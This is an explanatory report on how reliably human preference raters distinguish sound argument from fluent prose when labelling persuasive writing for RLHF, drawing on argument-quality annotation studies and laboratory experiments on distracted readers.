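# How reliably human raters tell sound argument from fluent text in preference data for persuasive writing

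## What preference raters judge, and how soundness differs from fluency

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, commonly tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they chose. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. The people choosing are often crowd raters, who do paid judging work through an online platform or a contractor and usually have no training in how to analyse arguments.

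When a request calls for persuasive writing, such as a letter to a council, a speech or an opinion column, a rater may prefer one text because it gives better reasons or because it reads better. The label records which text the rater chose but not why, so a model tuned on many such labels learns whatever the raters rewarded. How often they reward the reasoning and how often the prose is an empirical question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

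### From a choice to a tuned model

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process into three stages. Developers first train a general-purpose model on good example answers. In the second stage, that model writes several responses to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. Production teams usually keep updating the labels and the reward model, so rater bias can enter at several points, though developers also have several chances to notice it.

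*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a messy commercial process for collecting preference labels. A developer finds a vendor, agrees on long instructions full of corner cases, and receives the data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks a preference on a scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used eight steps, which rules out ties, but the developers still reduced each answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. A rater who slightly preferred A therefore supplied the same label as one who thought B worthless.

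In preference data, "chosen" means better than the other response, not necessarily correct. As Lambert points out, a model can learn from the comparison even when every response to a prompt is wrong. In mathematics, developers can avoid this problem by checking answers automatically and pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, but they can't do this for a persuasive letter about traffic because it has no answer key.

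The reward model then gives each response a single score. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, this score compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used. The usual formula for this step, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response, and it has no separate term for reasoning. If raters consistently prefer longer or more polite answers, the reward model will therefore score such answers higher, as the course lecture *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025) points out. Direct Preference Optimization is one of the newer methods that do without a reward model, but it still learns from raters' comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes it as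 a one-stage alternative.

### Three families of argument quality

Theorists since Aristotle have proposed many criteria for judging arguments. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) sorted these into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, including overall quality. The dimensions fall into three families. Logical quality is how well the premises support the conclusion, rhetorical quality is how the argument affects an audience, and dialectical quality is how much it helps settle a disagreement. "Argument quality" is the broad term for all of these.

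The main logical dimension is cogency, which requires an argument's premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Premises are acceptable if the audience has rational grounds to believe them. Theorists require this rather than truth because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. Premises are relevant if they lend the conclusion some support, and sufficient if together they give enough reason to draw it. In this report, soundness means the degree to which an argument meets these conditions.

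Logicians use "sound" more strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument sound only if all its premises are true and its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues observe in *Argumentation Quality Assessment* that few real-life arguments pass this pass-or-fail test. Most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning they give good reason for a conclusion that further information could still overturn. Nearly all arguments about what a council ought to do are defeasible, so the strict test would fail the good ones along with the bad, and a rater needs the graded notion.

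The rhetorical family centres on effectiveness, which means success in persuading the audience. The dimensions under it are the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of style, and arrangement. Fluency, the ease and smoothness with which a text reads, is related to these dimensions and is closest to clarity. But clarity also requires unambiguous language that keeps to the issue, and plenty of smooth writing is vague.

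Reasonableness is the central dimension in the dialectical family. An argument does well on this dimension if people on both sides could accept it as a contribution and it answers the foreseeable objections.

The same short text can do well in one family of qualities and poorly in another. The 2017 taxonomy paper gives the example of an argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and an execution violates that right. The logic seems fine and the wording is clear, but some readers, especially those upset by a particular case, will reject the first premise, and others may think the debate depends on something else.

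Differences of opinion about what makes an argument good can make it hard to use soundness as a standard for raters. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, surveyed 83 papers and identified the diversity of quality notions and the subjectivity of their perception as the main hurdles in the field. Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that raters can at least identify objectively bad arguments, whatever people think about good ones, and they extend the three conditions to a list of eight criteria for doing so. This is useful for preference labels because a rater comparing two texts often needs only to see that one of them has a flaw in its argument.

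### Soundness, fluency and persuasiveness apart

Persuasiveness is how far a text changes what its readers believe or intend, whether or not its reasoning holds. It often travels with soundness and with fluency, which makes the three easy to confuse, but each can occur alone:

- An engineer's memo shows from inspection records that a footbridge needs repair. The sentences are clumsy and out of order, and the committee gives up on page two. The memo is sound, and neither fluent nor persuasive.
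- A graceful newspaper column argues that the library should open on Sundays because its founder was fond of Sundays. Readers enjoy it and nobody changes their mind. The column has fluency and nothing else.
- A misspelt message goes round a neighbourhood: do not drink the tap water, someone's cousin heard something at the plant. Half the street buys bottled water. The message persuades without being sound or well written.

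The word "strong" obscures these differences. The taxonomy paper quotes the rhetorician Chaïm Perelman and a colleague, who asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Persuasion researchers have often used pretests to decide, counting an argument as strong if it evokes mostly favourable thoughts. A contribution to *ISSA Proceedings 2002* (2002) objects that this makes a famous result, that strong arguments persuade attentive readers better, true by definition.

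The practice also makes it harder to learn whether people notice bad reasoning. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examines the "weak" arguments that researchers had used in studies. Some described less attractive benefits than the strong versions did, some described consequences that did not matter to the participants, and some described consequences that the participants would not want, so they worked as counterarguments. A reader can reject an argument of the last kind without assessing any inference. Studies that use such weak arguments show that people respond to the consequences an argument describes, but are much weaker evidence of whether people would notice a faulty step towards a conclusion they like.

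Raters' explanations of their choices give some evidence that they care about content, or at least say they do. In a corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues analysed, crowd workers had compared debate-portal arguments and explained why one was more convincing. Of the 736 pairs in the analysis, 536 carried a label saying that the better argument had more details, facts or examples, or had better or deeper reasoning. Only 86 carried the label "clear", "crisp" or "well-written". But the more common label combines facts with reasoning, and a text can include many facts that don't support its conclusion.

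### Agreement, correctness and two kinds of error

Developers who worry about label quality usually look first at how often raters agree. Agreement is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure correctness, because raters can agree on the wrong label or disagree when some of them are right.

Careful raters may still disagree. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) showed three annotators with advanced training in linguistics a forum post that seems to defend censorship. The annotators rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 on a five-point scale. The post has several marks of irony, including an "um" and a capitalised "Our Leader". A reader who takes it as satire is judging a different argument from one who takes it literally.

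Raters may also agree on the wrong text. If 70% of a pool of raters would choose the sound text in a pair, two raters drawn at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would agree just as often if 70% of the pool chose the flawed text, but most of their agreement would then be on the wrong choice.

Rating errors can be random or systematic. Random label noise consists of errors that favour neither kind of text, such as mouse slips and lapses of attention. These errors tend to cancel out. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the sound text, a majority of 5 raters chooses it about 84% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. Systematic label bias consists of errors that lean the same way across raters. If each rater instead has a 70% chance of choosing the flawed text, the majority of 25 is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes it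 wrong more often. A reward model averages over many different pairs rather than many votes on one pair, but this doesn't remove a shared bias either.

Several known biases in preference data favor qualities other than soundness. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, answers that flatter the user's opinions, and good openings. He adds that developers find length and formatting biases easier to detect and mitigate in training than flattery. A preference for polished but faulty arguments is presumably also among the harder biases to detect and mitigate, since one has to follow the argument to find the fault.

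### Two texts about a school street

A conflict pair helps show whether a rater favors soundness or fluency. It consists of two texts that argue for the same conclusion, one sound but plainly written, the other fluent but flawed. In the pair below, both texts argue that a council should close Mill Lane, the road outside a primary school, to cars at the beginning and end of the school day. The towns and figures are invented.

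The plain text:

> The council should close Mill Lane to cars at school times. In January 2023, four towns in the county began closing the roads outside their schools at those times. Four other towns of similar size and traffic did not. Before 2023, injuries on these roads had been level, at about 60 a year in each group. In 2023 and 2024, the towns that closed the roads had 35 a year, and the others had 59. None of the eight towns put in speed cameras or changed a speed limit in that time. Injuries on nearby streets stayed the same in both groups. Mill Lane is the same kind of road.

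The polished text:

> The council should close Mill Lane to cars at school times, as Harwick's experience shows. In 2021, when speed cameras went up outside the school there, the street saw 20 injuries. The next year it saw 16, and the year after that 12. Then, in January 2024, Harwick closed the street to cars at school times, and that year's count dropped to 8. Injuries had fallen by more than half on a road that families once hurried along in fear, and the closure made the difference. It will work just as well for our children.

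The polished text's only error may be crediting the closure with the drop in injuries. Injuries in Harwick had been falling by four a year since the cameras went up, and they fell by four again in the year of the closure. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 8 injuries in 2024 even with the street still open. The figures are acceptable and relevant as premises, but they are not sufficient, because they provide no evidence that the closure did anything the cameras were not already doing.

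The plain text compares towns that closed their roads with similar towns that did not, so a general decline in accidents would have shown up in both groups. It also rules out cameras and answers the natural objection that the danger merely moves to the next street, which is a dialectical merit. This is not proof, because towns that choose to close a road may be keener on road safety in other ways. Both texts fail by the logician's standard, since neither guarantees its conclusion, but only the plain text gives the council a real reason.

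Both texts deliberately recommend the same policy, so a rater's opinion of it cannot decide the choice. If one text favoured the closure and the other opposed it, a rater who drives to work might choose on that basis alone. Wachsmuth and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, cite two studies in which the audience's personality or ideology often influenced a text's persuasive effect more than its language did. The texts are also nearly the same length. They differ in more than smoothness, though, because the Harwick text has a vivid phrase about frightened families and a more assertive ending. A vote for it would therefore show that the rater chose it for something other than its reasoning, but not which feature of the style influenced the choice.

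Good writing is part of what makes a persuasive text good, so a rater who picks the Harwick text may not have made a mistake. Clarity also supports the logic, since vague language can cause fallacies, as Wachsmuth and colleagues note in the taxonomy paper. If two texts are equally well reasoned, the better-written one should win. And if raters are asked only which letter would persuade more residents, a vote for Harwick may well be accurate.

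The problem arises when raters choose a text for its prose, but the instructions asked which text argues better or a developer later treats the label as evidence of that. Because the label applies to the whole text, training rewards the conclusion that the rater wrongly credited as established, along with the pleasant sentences around it. This can go unnoticed for a long time on ordinary pairs, because when the better-reasoned text is also better written, a rater who followed the argument and one who only enjoyed the prose give the same label.

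## Annotation records: how far raters agree and how they work

Argument-quality researchers have collected scores for the same arguments from experts, students and crowd workers, often with separate questions about reasoning and prose. An ordinary preference label combines the two, so these datasets are a good place to look for differences between how raters judge reasoning and how they judge prose. However, most of the texts are short posts by members of the public, and many are badly written. People who rate chatbot answers see fewer spelling mistakes and probably more fallacies written in fluent prose.

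### Experts, crowd workers and students on the same 304 arguments

The taxonomy of 15 quality dimensions came with a trial. Three experts scored 304 arguments from a debate portal on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The usual measure of agreement in this field is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

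Raters who always agree have an alpha of 1, and raters who assign scores at random have an alpha of about 0. A negative value means they disagree more than they would by chance.

For the two experts who agreed most on each dimension, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) report alphas from 0.17 to 0.45 for all three experts together. The experts had practiced beforehand. In an earlier pilot, seven of the researchers scored 20 comments, and their alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They then rewrote the guidelines.

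Agreement on the same ratings looks much higher in raw percentages. On every dimension, at least two of the three experts gave the same score to more than 87% of the arguments, but three people picking among three scores at random would produce a majority 78% of the time. The contrast is extreme for global sufficiency, which is whether a text adequately rebuts foreseeable objections. At least two experts agreed on 98% of the arguments, yet the alpha for the pair who agreed most was 0.27. The percentage was high partly because few texts rebutted any objection, so the majority gave about three quarters of them the bottom score.

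Wachsmuth and colleagues then gave the same arguments to 102 crowd workers, collecting ten ratings per argument and offering $0.10 per rating. They combined the ratings both with a plain average and with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability and gives unreliable workers less weight. The table below compares their results with the alphas from Mirzakhmedova and colleagues for the experts and for a group of students.

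| Quality dimension | Three experts with each other | Students with each other | Crowd average with experts | Crowd (MACE) with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Local sufficiency (premises are enough) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Global sufficiency (objections answered) | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Effectiveness | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Clarity | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
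| Appropriateness of language | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Arrangement | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With plain averages, the crowd came closest to the experts on wording and order and was far from them on whether the premises are enough, as one would expect if untrained people judge prose more reliably than reasoning. With MACE, however, the crowd came closer to the experts on cogency than on appropriateness, so the contrast depends on how one combines the ratings. Agreement with the experts was lowest on global sufficiency under both methods. Workers also chose "cannot judge" most often for that dimension. They chose it for about 4% of all ratings, while the experts almost never used it.

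Wachsmuth and colleagues also split the crowd into two groups of five and compared each group's average ratings with the experts'. On appropriateness, which concerns wording, the two groups agreed with the experts to a similar degree, with alphas of 0.48 and 0.43. The groups differed much more on the two dimensions that concern support, with alphas of 0.38 and 0.05 on cogency and 0.34 and −0.04 on local sufficiency. This was a single split of one crowd, so luck may have played a part, but the results suggest that three or five labels per item may not reliably capture reasoning.

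Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that the crowd handled the task almost as well as the experts. Their comparison favors the crowd, because averaging ten ratings removes much of the random error, whereas the experts' alphas measure agreement between individuals. If the crowd's errors were only random, its average should have agreed with the experts' average considerably better than one expert agrees with another.

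The students in the table were 108 undergraduates with no background in the field, who each received ten arguments and a simplified set of definitions. Across all dimensions, their alpha with each other was 0.37, against 0.40 for the experts. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues pooled the two groups, it dropped to 0.25. Raters agreed more within their own group than with the other, and the students gave high scores more often. The students' 0.37 is also somewhat inflated, because where more than three students had rated an argument, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. The simplified definitions may explain some of the gap between the groups. Still, a developer who looked only at agreement among the students would have seen a figure close to the experts' and could not have known from it that the students were applying a different standard.

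The same study shows how easily agreement can rise for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers had two language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now several generations old, score the arguments several times, and treated each run as a separate annotator. When the prompt did not ask for an explanation, PaLM 2's runs had an alpha of 0.98 or more with each other. Adding five of its ratings to those of the three experts raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. Near-copies of one opinion will raise alpha whether the opinion is right or wrong, but the researchers took the increase as a sign that models can be valuable additional annotators. They do concede that nobody has shown that repeated runs can stand in for different people.

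### What simpler instructions changed

Giving each text fifteen scores is a lot of work for a rater paid ten cents. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) reduced the scores to four: cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. They turned the finer dimensions into questions that raters read but did not have to answer. One question for cogency was "Do the justifications provide enough support to draw a conclusion?" The questions for effectiveness covered the author's qualifications, the emotions the text evokes and how easy it is to understand.

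The researchers tried the new version on 200 of the 304 arguments, again with ten crowd ratings each. The alpha between the crowd average and the original experts rose from 0.27 to 0.46 for cogency, from 0.13 to 0.48 for effectiveness, from 0.33 to 0.48 for reasonableness, and from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality. The earlier figures are from Wachsmuth and colleagues. Ng and colleagues print two of them differently, apparently because of a copying error.

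This result gives the most reason to hope that untrained raters can judge reasoning. A guiding question about support may remind raters to look for it. But the second crowd were also different workers with fewer scores to give, so the improvement can't be attributed to the questions alone.

The gain did not occur in every kind of text. The full collection, GAQCorpus, has 5,285 arguments from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews. Lauscher and colleagues compared the average crowd score with the average score of trained linguists on the texts that both groups had rated. Alpha was between 0.42 and 0.53 on the question-and-answer posts, depending on the dimension, and about 0.3 on the reviews. On the debate posts, it was 0.14 for cogency, 0.11 for effectiveness and 0.21 for reasonableness.

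Debate posts are the closest of the three to persuasive writing, and Ng and colleagues had considered them the most straightforward to annotate. One explanation is that raters worked through the debate posts first, when they had the least practice. Another is that people read these texts differently. In pilot rounds, the linguists agreed little on the cogency of debate posts (alpha = 0.22). The satirical-looking defence of censorship that three of them disagreed about came from these forums. When trained readers disagree about what an author means, a crowd worker whose rating differs from their average has not necessarily missed a flaw.

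### Asking about a friend's speech

IBM's researchers simplified rating further by asking for one judgment. They needed large collections of rated arguments for software that turns public contributions into a speech. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) gathered about 6,300 arguments of 8 to 36 words. They told raters to disregard their own opinions and answer yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech on the topic use the argument "as is". An argument's score was the share of raters who said yes.

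A rater can give the same "yes" because the argument is sound, because it would be well received or because it needs no editing. Agreement was correspondingly low, with Toledo and colleagues finding an average Cohen's kappa of 0.1. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, much as alpha does. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, repeated the exercise with 30,497 arguments and found 0.12. If two raters each said yes to 70% of arguments, they would agree on 58% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 would correspond to agreement on about 63%.

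These raters read the arguments, at least in part. They also had to say whether each argument was for or against the proposal, and their average kappa on this question was 0.69 in the first study and 0.83 in the second. Both teams took this as a sign of careful reading and attributed the low agreement on quality to that question being subjective. This interpretation is reasonable but limited, because a reader can often tell which side a text is on from a few words, which takes much less attention than checking whether its reasons support its conclusion.

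Toledo and colleagues also collected 14,000 comparisons between two arguments on the same side, which are effectively preference labels. Average kappa was 0.42, which corresponds to two raters agreeing on about 71% of pairs if each text is equally likely to win. Comparing two texts is plausibly easier than judging one alone, but the researchers also made a clear winner more likely by choosing pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2. When a developer has raters compare two answers from the same model, the answers will often be closer than that.

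The question had also changed. Raters now had to say which argument "would have been preferred by most people" to support or oppose the proposal. Under these instructions, a rater who spots a flaw but expects most people to miss it should pick the flawed argument.

The comparisons were very consistent by the usual tests. When new raters judged 500 of the pairs a few months later, the share choosing each argument correlated at 0.81 with the first round. Where raters preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C in 96.2% of the 892 cases that the researchers could check. These results rule out random clicking, but raters who consistently favored good phrasing would pass both tests just as well as raters who consistently recognized good reasons.

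Gretz and colleagues investigated what their yes-or-no scores had captured. Three experienced annotators, who did not know the crowd's scores, rated 100 of the arguments on ten dimensions of the taxonomy. Arguments in the crowd's top fifth scored higher than those in the bottom fifth on all ten. The gap was widest on global relevance (0.72 points on a three-point scale), meaning whether the text helps to settle the issue, and on effectiveness (0.64). So the crowd rewarded more than well-written sentences. However, the researchers left out five dimensions, including credibility, emotional appeal, appropriateness and arrangement, which make up most of the rhetorical family. They therefore could not tell how much these qualities affected the crowd's scores.

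### Separate questions about logic and style

When a vague question mixes reasoning with prose, the obvious remedy is to ask about each separately. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, had crowd workers compare pairs drawn from 1,271 debate-portal arguments. For logical quality they asked which text had "the better logical structure", for rhetorical quality which had "the better style of speech", and for dialectical quality which "would be more useful in a debate". Each question came with a good and a bad example and an explanation of both. The researchers then turned 41,859 judgments into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties.

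The scores for logic and style correlated at 0.63. Logic and usefulness in a debate correlated at 0.55, so an argument's logic score was, if anything, a slightly better guide to its style score than to its usefulness score. This may be because people who write well also tend to reason well. Experts' scores for the three families correlate even more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.81. Workers may also have scored pleasant texts generously on everything, or taken "logical structure" to mean paragraphs and connecting words. The correlations are consistent with all three explanations. Only one worker judged each pair on each question, so the scores also contain considerable individual error, which tends to lower correlations.

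Given these figures, naming a quality on a rating form is almost certainly not enough to make raters judge it in isolation. If a developer adds a separate "reasoning" box, raters may use it to record their overall impression again.

### How far length alone predicts the choice

Length is the easiest style cue to count, and several of these collections include a test of it. Toledo and colleagues tested how well word count alone predicted raters' choices. In an older set of debate-portal pairs, it predicted the choice correctly for 76% of pairs, compared with 83% for a language model they had trained on such choices. In their own collection, where the two arguments in a pair differed in length by at most 20%, length was right for 55% of pairs and the trained model for 80%.

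On the older pairs, a model that only counted words would have appeared quite good at recognising convincing arguments. Raters may not have been swayed by length itself, since longer posts usually contain more information, and raters of that corpus often cited the extra information as their reason. But a reward model trained on those labels cannot separate a preference for information from a preference for length.

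Gienapp and colleagues found that a text's length correlated at about 0.64 with each of its scores for logic, style and usefulness. Among texts of more than 100 words, the correlations fell to 0.37, 0.37 and 0.28. The researchers argued that much of the overall effect came from very short texts that deserved their low scores, rather than from workers voting for long texts without reading them. The point about short texts is fair, since justifying a claim takes some space. But the drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlation usually shrinks over a narrower range of lengths, whatever its cause.

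Raters also sometimes looked past poor presentation. Toledo and colleagues examined the pairs that their trained model got wrong with the most confidence. In one, about banning fossil fuels, raters preferred a misspelt argument about acid rain and environmental damage to a cleanly written one about making room for alternatives. In a recurring type of error, the model scored the better-phrased text higher, while raters chose the more persuasive one. Because the researchers specifically selected the model's mistakes, these examples don't show how common this is. They do show that crowd workers can overlook bad spelling, and that a model trained on their choices may penalise it more than they did.

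### Filters that reward agreement

Few of the published labels come from unscreened crowd workers. For the single arguments, Toledo and colleagues discarded the ratings of workers who failed at least 20% of the hidden test questions, who agreed too little with others about which side a text was on, or who said yes at least 80% of the time. Gretz and colleagues started with 600 workers who had agreed well with others in earlier tasks, and still removed 5% to 10% of the workers in a typical batch for failing test questions.

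Those test questions asked whether an argument was for or against the proposal, which has a right answer. For the pairs, Toledo and colleagues had to test judgments of quality, which have no independently correct answer, so they used pairs on which other raters had largely agreed and treated the majority's choice as correct. They alerted workers who got a test question wrong, and excluded data from those who failed 30% or more or whose average kappa with other workers was below 0.15. Workers could contest a test question they thought unfair. To train their models, the researchers used only the pairs on which at least 70% of raters agreed, about 9,100 of the 14,000.

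Such filters are good at removing people who click at random, but they cannot tell a careless worker from a careful one who disagrees with the majority. If most of a pool falls for a certain kind of polished fallacy, a worker who notices it will fail test questions, receive alerts and perhaps have their labels removed from the data. Agreement among the remaining raters will then be higher than before.

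The weighted score that Gretz and colleagues recommend can have the same effect more gradually. They give each worker a reliability, which is the worker's average kappa with others, and define the score of an argument as

score = (summed reliability of workers who said yes) ÷ (summed reliability of all workers who answered)

Suppose that ten workers rate a fluent but flawed argument. Six judge it sound, and each has a reliability of 0.15 because they usually side with the majority. The other four see the flaw, but each has a reliability of only 0.05 because they have disagreed with the majority before, when they caught flaws the rest missed. The plain average is 0.60. Weighting by reliability raises the flawed argument's score to 0.90 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.82.

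The formula works as intended if the unreliable workers are merely inattentive. Gretz and colleagues tested it by asking workers to compare pairs of arguments that the weighted score and the plain average ranked in opposite orders. The workers agreed with the weighted score in 59% of the pairs. But these workers came from the same selected group, so any bias the group shared would have counted in the formula's favour.

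### Pay, speed and automation

Pay can give a rough idea of how long raters spend on a text. Gienapp and colleagues paid $0.08 for a task of five comparisons. They report that this ensured an hourly rate of at least $8, which requires a worker to finish each task in 36 seconds, or about seven seconds per pair. Yet roughly two thirds of the arguments had more than 100 words, and two such texts take at least 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. Either many workers judged long pairs without reading them in full, or they read them properly and earned closer to $1.15 an hour.

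Raters can see a text's length, paragraphing and capitalization at a glance, but they need more time to follow an inference. This might explain why length correlated equally with all three of the qualities that the researchers asked about, but the study did not test this by comparing slow workers with fast ones. Comparing studies doesn't isolate the effect of speed either, because the IBM teams used many raters per item and strict filters, but also much shorter arguments and different questions. None of these collections randomly assigned workers to hurried and unhurried conditions, as the laboratory experiments in the next section do.

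Some workers may not be judging the texts. Mestre (2023), in *Crowdsourcing arguments from debates and its implications in machine learning*, says researchers speak of a "crisis of crowdsourcing" after many came to suspect that annotators use bots or do not engage seriously with the work. A bot that clicks at random adds noise, which agreement checks will catch. But if several workers paste their pairs into the same chatbot, their labels will match much as PaLM 2's repeated runs did, and a filter based on agreement will rate them as the most reliable workers in the pool.

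Experienced annotators don't necessarily agree more than a general crowd. Mestre had an online crowd and a smaller in-house group label pairs of sentences from televised debates between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, marking whether one sentence supported the other, attacked it or did neither. He expected the in-house group, who did such work regularly, to agree more, but agreement was similarly low in both groups. He suggests that the task may be too complex for crowd annotation even with experienced workers. Judging whether one sentence supports another is a smaller task than judging a whole letter to a council, and a rater who can't do the first reliably has little basis for the second except the general impression the letter makes.

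## Laboratory experiments on hurried and distracted readers

Testing whether hurry itself makes raters worse requires an experiment, and psychologists have run suitable ones since the 1960s. They give all participants the same texts, distract or rush some at random, and compare the groups' conclusions. Most participants were students giving their own opinion of a proposal, not raters choosing between two texts, so the results apply only indirectly to preference labels.

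### What the theories predict

Most of these experiments test dual-process theories of persuasion, according to which people judge a message partly by thinking through its arguments and partly by using easier guides, such as who wrote it. The best known is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message's arguments and adding thoughts of one's own. Readers do this when they have both the motivation and the ability. When they lack either, they rely more on peripheral cues, which are features they can use without weighing the arguments. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar, but it allows both kinds of thinking to operate together, so a reader can weigh the arguments and still be swayed by an expert's byline.

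A crowd rater may lack the motivation to evaluate an argument carefully, because a careless answer pays as much as a careful one, and may lack the ability because of a deadline or a television playing in the room. Fluent prose is a plausible peripheral cue, although the experiments below mostly use other cues.

The theories predict that inattention weakens the effect of argument strength and strengthens the effect of peripheral cues. Either could happen without the other, and weaker sensitivity to arguments could seriously harm preference labels even if polish counted for no more than before. Suppose that attentive raters give the sound text in a conflict pair 1.25 points for its reasoning and the flawed text 0.40 points for its polish, on the Bradley–Terry scale. The sound text then leads by 0.85 points and wins about 70% of the time. If distraction halves the credit for reasoning and leaves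 the credit for polish unchanged, the sound text wins 56% of the time. If distraction removes the credit for reasoning, the sound text wins only 40% of the time, so most labels favour the flawed text.

### The tuition experiment of 1976

*Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 132 students listened to either a strong or a weak case for raising tuition fees while keeping track of flashes on a screen. The researchers set the distraction at one of four levels, from none to high. They standardised the students' agreement with the proposal, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

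Without distraction, agreement averaged 0.66 after the strong case and −0.84 after the weak one, a gap of 1.50. At the highest level of distraction, it averaged −0.11 after the strong case and 0.23 after the weak one, so the students no longer agreed more with the strong case.

According to the theory, listeners normally argue in their heads against a weak case and have approving thoughts about a strong one, and distraction interrupts both. Agreement with the weak case rose more (by 1.07) than agreement with the strong case fell (by 0.77). A busy rater might therefore stop penalising bad arguments as well as fail to reward good ones. These students had a personal reason to look for faults, since they stood to pay more. A rater with no stake in Mill Lane may not argue back much even without distractions.

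The experiment was small, with only 5 to 11 students in each cell of the full design. Even with the cells pooled for each combination of message and distraction, each average comes from about 16 or 17 students, so a difference between two averages could easily be off by 0.7 in either direction. The gap without distraction is well above that. At the highest level of distraction, the results are consistent with either a modest remaining preference for the strong case or none.

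### Café noise and extra time

Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, examined which step of a reader's thinking distraction interrupts. In their first experiment, 83 students had five minutes to read, only once, a newsletter of about 657 words. It gave either four strong or four weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Everyone heard a recording of quiet café noise. For the distracted half, the recording also included a loud conversation in which a male student was trying to get to know a female student.

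The researchers also manipulated the students' mood, as a cue unrelated to the arguments. Before reading, the students wrote to a friend about an experience that had made them very happy or very angry, and drank either cola or bitter tonic water. Another experiment, with 164 students, was the same except that it allowed ten minutes for reading. The table shows how much the strong arguments and the good mood each changed the students' answers.

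| Difference in the students' answers | 5 minutes, quiet | 5 minutes, distracted | 10 minutes, quiet | 10 minutes, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong minus weak arguments: attitude (−5 to 5) | 2.61 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Strong minus weak arguments: likelihood of the consequences described (0 to 10) | 2.08 | 2.10 | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| Strong minus weak arguments: desirability of those consequences (−5 to 5) | 4.33 | 3.22 | 3.75 | 3.48 |
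| Strong minus weak arguments: votes for the exams (percentage points) | 51 | 38 | 46 | 26 |
| Good minus bad mood: attitude (−5 to 5) | −0.73 | 1.79 | −0.28 | 1.16 |

With five minutes, both predictions held for attitudes. Distraction cut the effect of the arguments from 2.61 points to 0.62, and mood affected the distracted students' attitudes much more than the others'. However, several of the attitude questions asked whether voting for the exams felt pleasant or would improve the student's mood, so a good mood may have affected the answers directly. Mood is also a state of the reader, not a feature of the text, so the mood result is only indirect evidence about polished prose.

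When asked how likely each consequence was, the distracted students still distinguished the strong arguments from the weak ones about as sharply as the others did. Albarracin and Wyer conclude that distracted readers can evaluate points one by one but often fail to combine them into an overall view. Raters need such an overall view to give an ordinary preference label. If Albarracin and Wyer are right, busy raters might do better when asked about the premises and their support before choosing. The students' votes are another reason not to assume that distraction removes all sensitivity to argument strength. Even with the loud conversation playing, the strong newsletter raised the vote for the exams by 38 points, and the difference from the quiet group was not statistically significant.

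When students had ten minutes instead of five, distraction no longer changed the effect of the arguments on their attitudes. The gap in attitudes between the strong and weak newsletters rose from 0.62 to 1.10 among distracted students and fell from 2.61 to 1.05 among undistracted students. Albarracin and Wyer take this to mean that extra time lets distracted readers finish their thinking, but most of the convergence came from the smaller gap among undistracted students. The researchers suggest that students with time to spare may have argued back against the strong newsletter too. They also tested the two time limits in separate experiments, so they didn't assign students at random to five minutes or ten. In their abstract, they write that extra time reduced the influence of mood, but in their results they describe it as unchanged.

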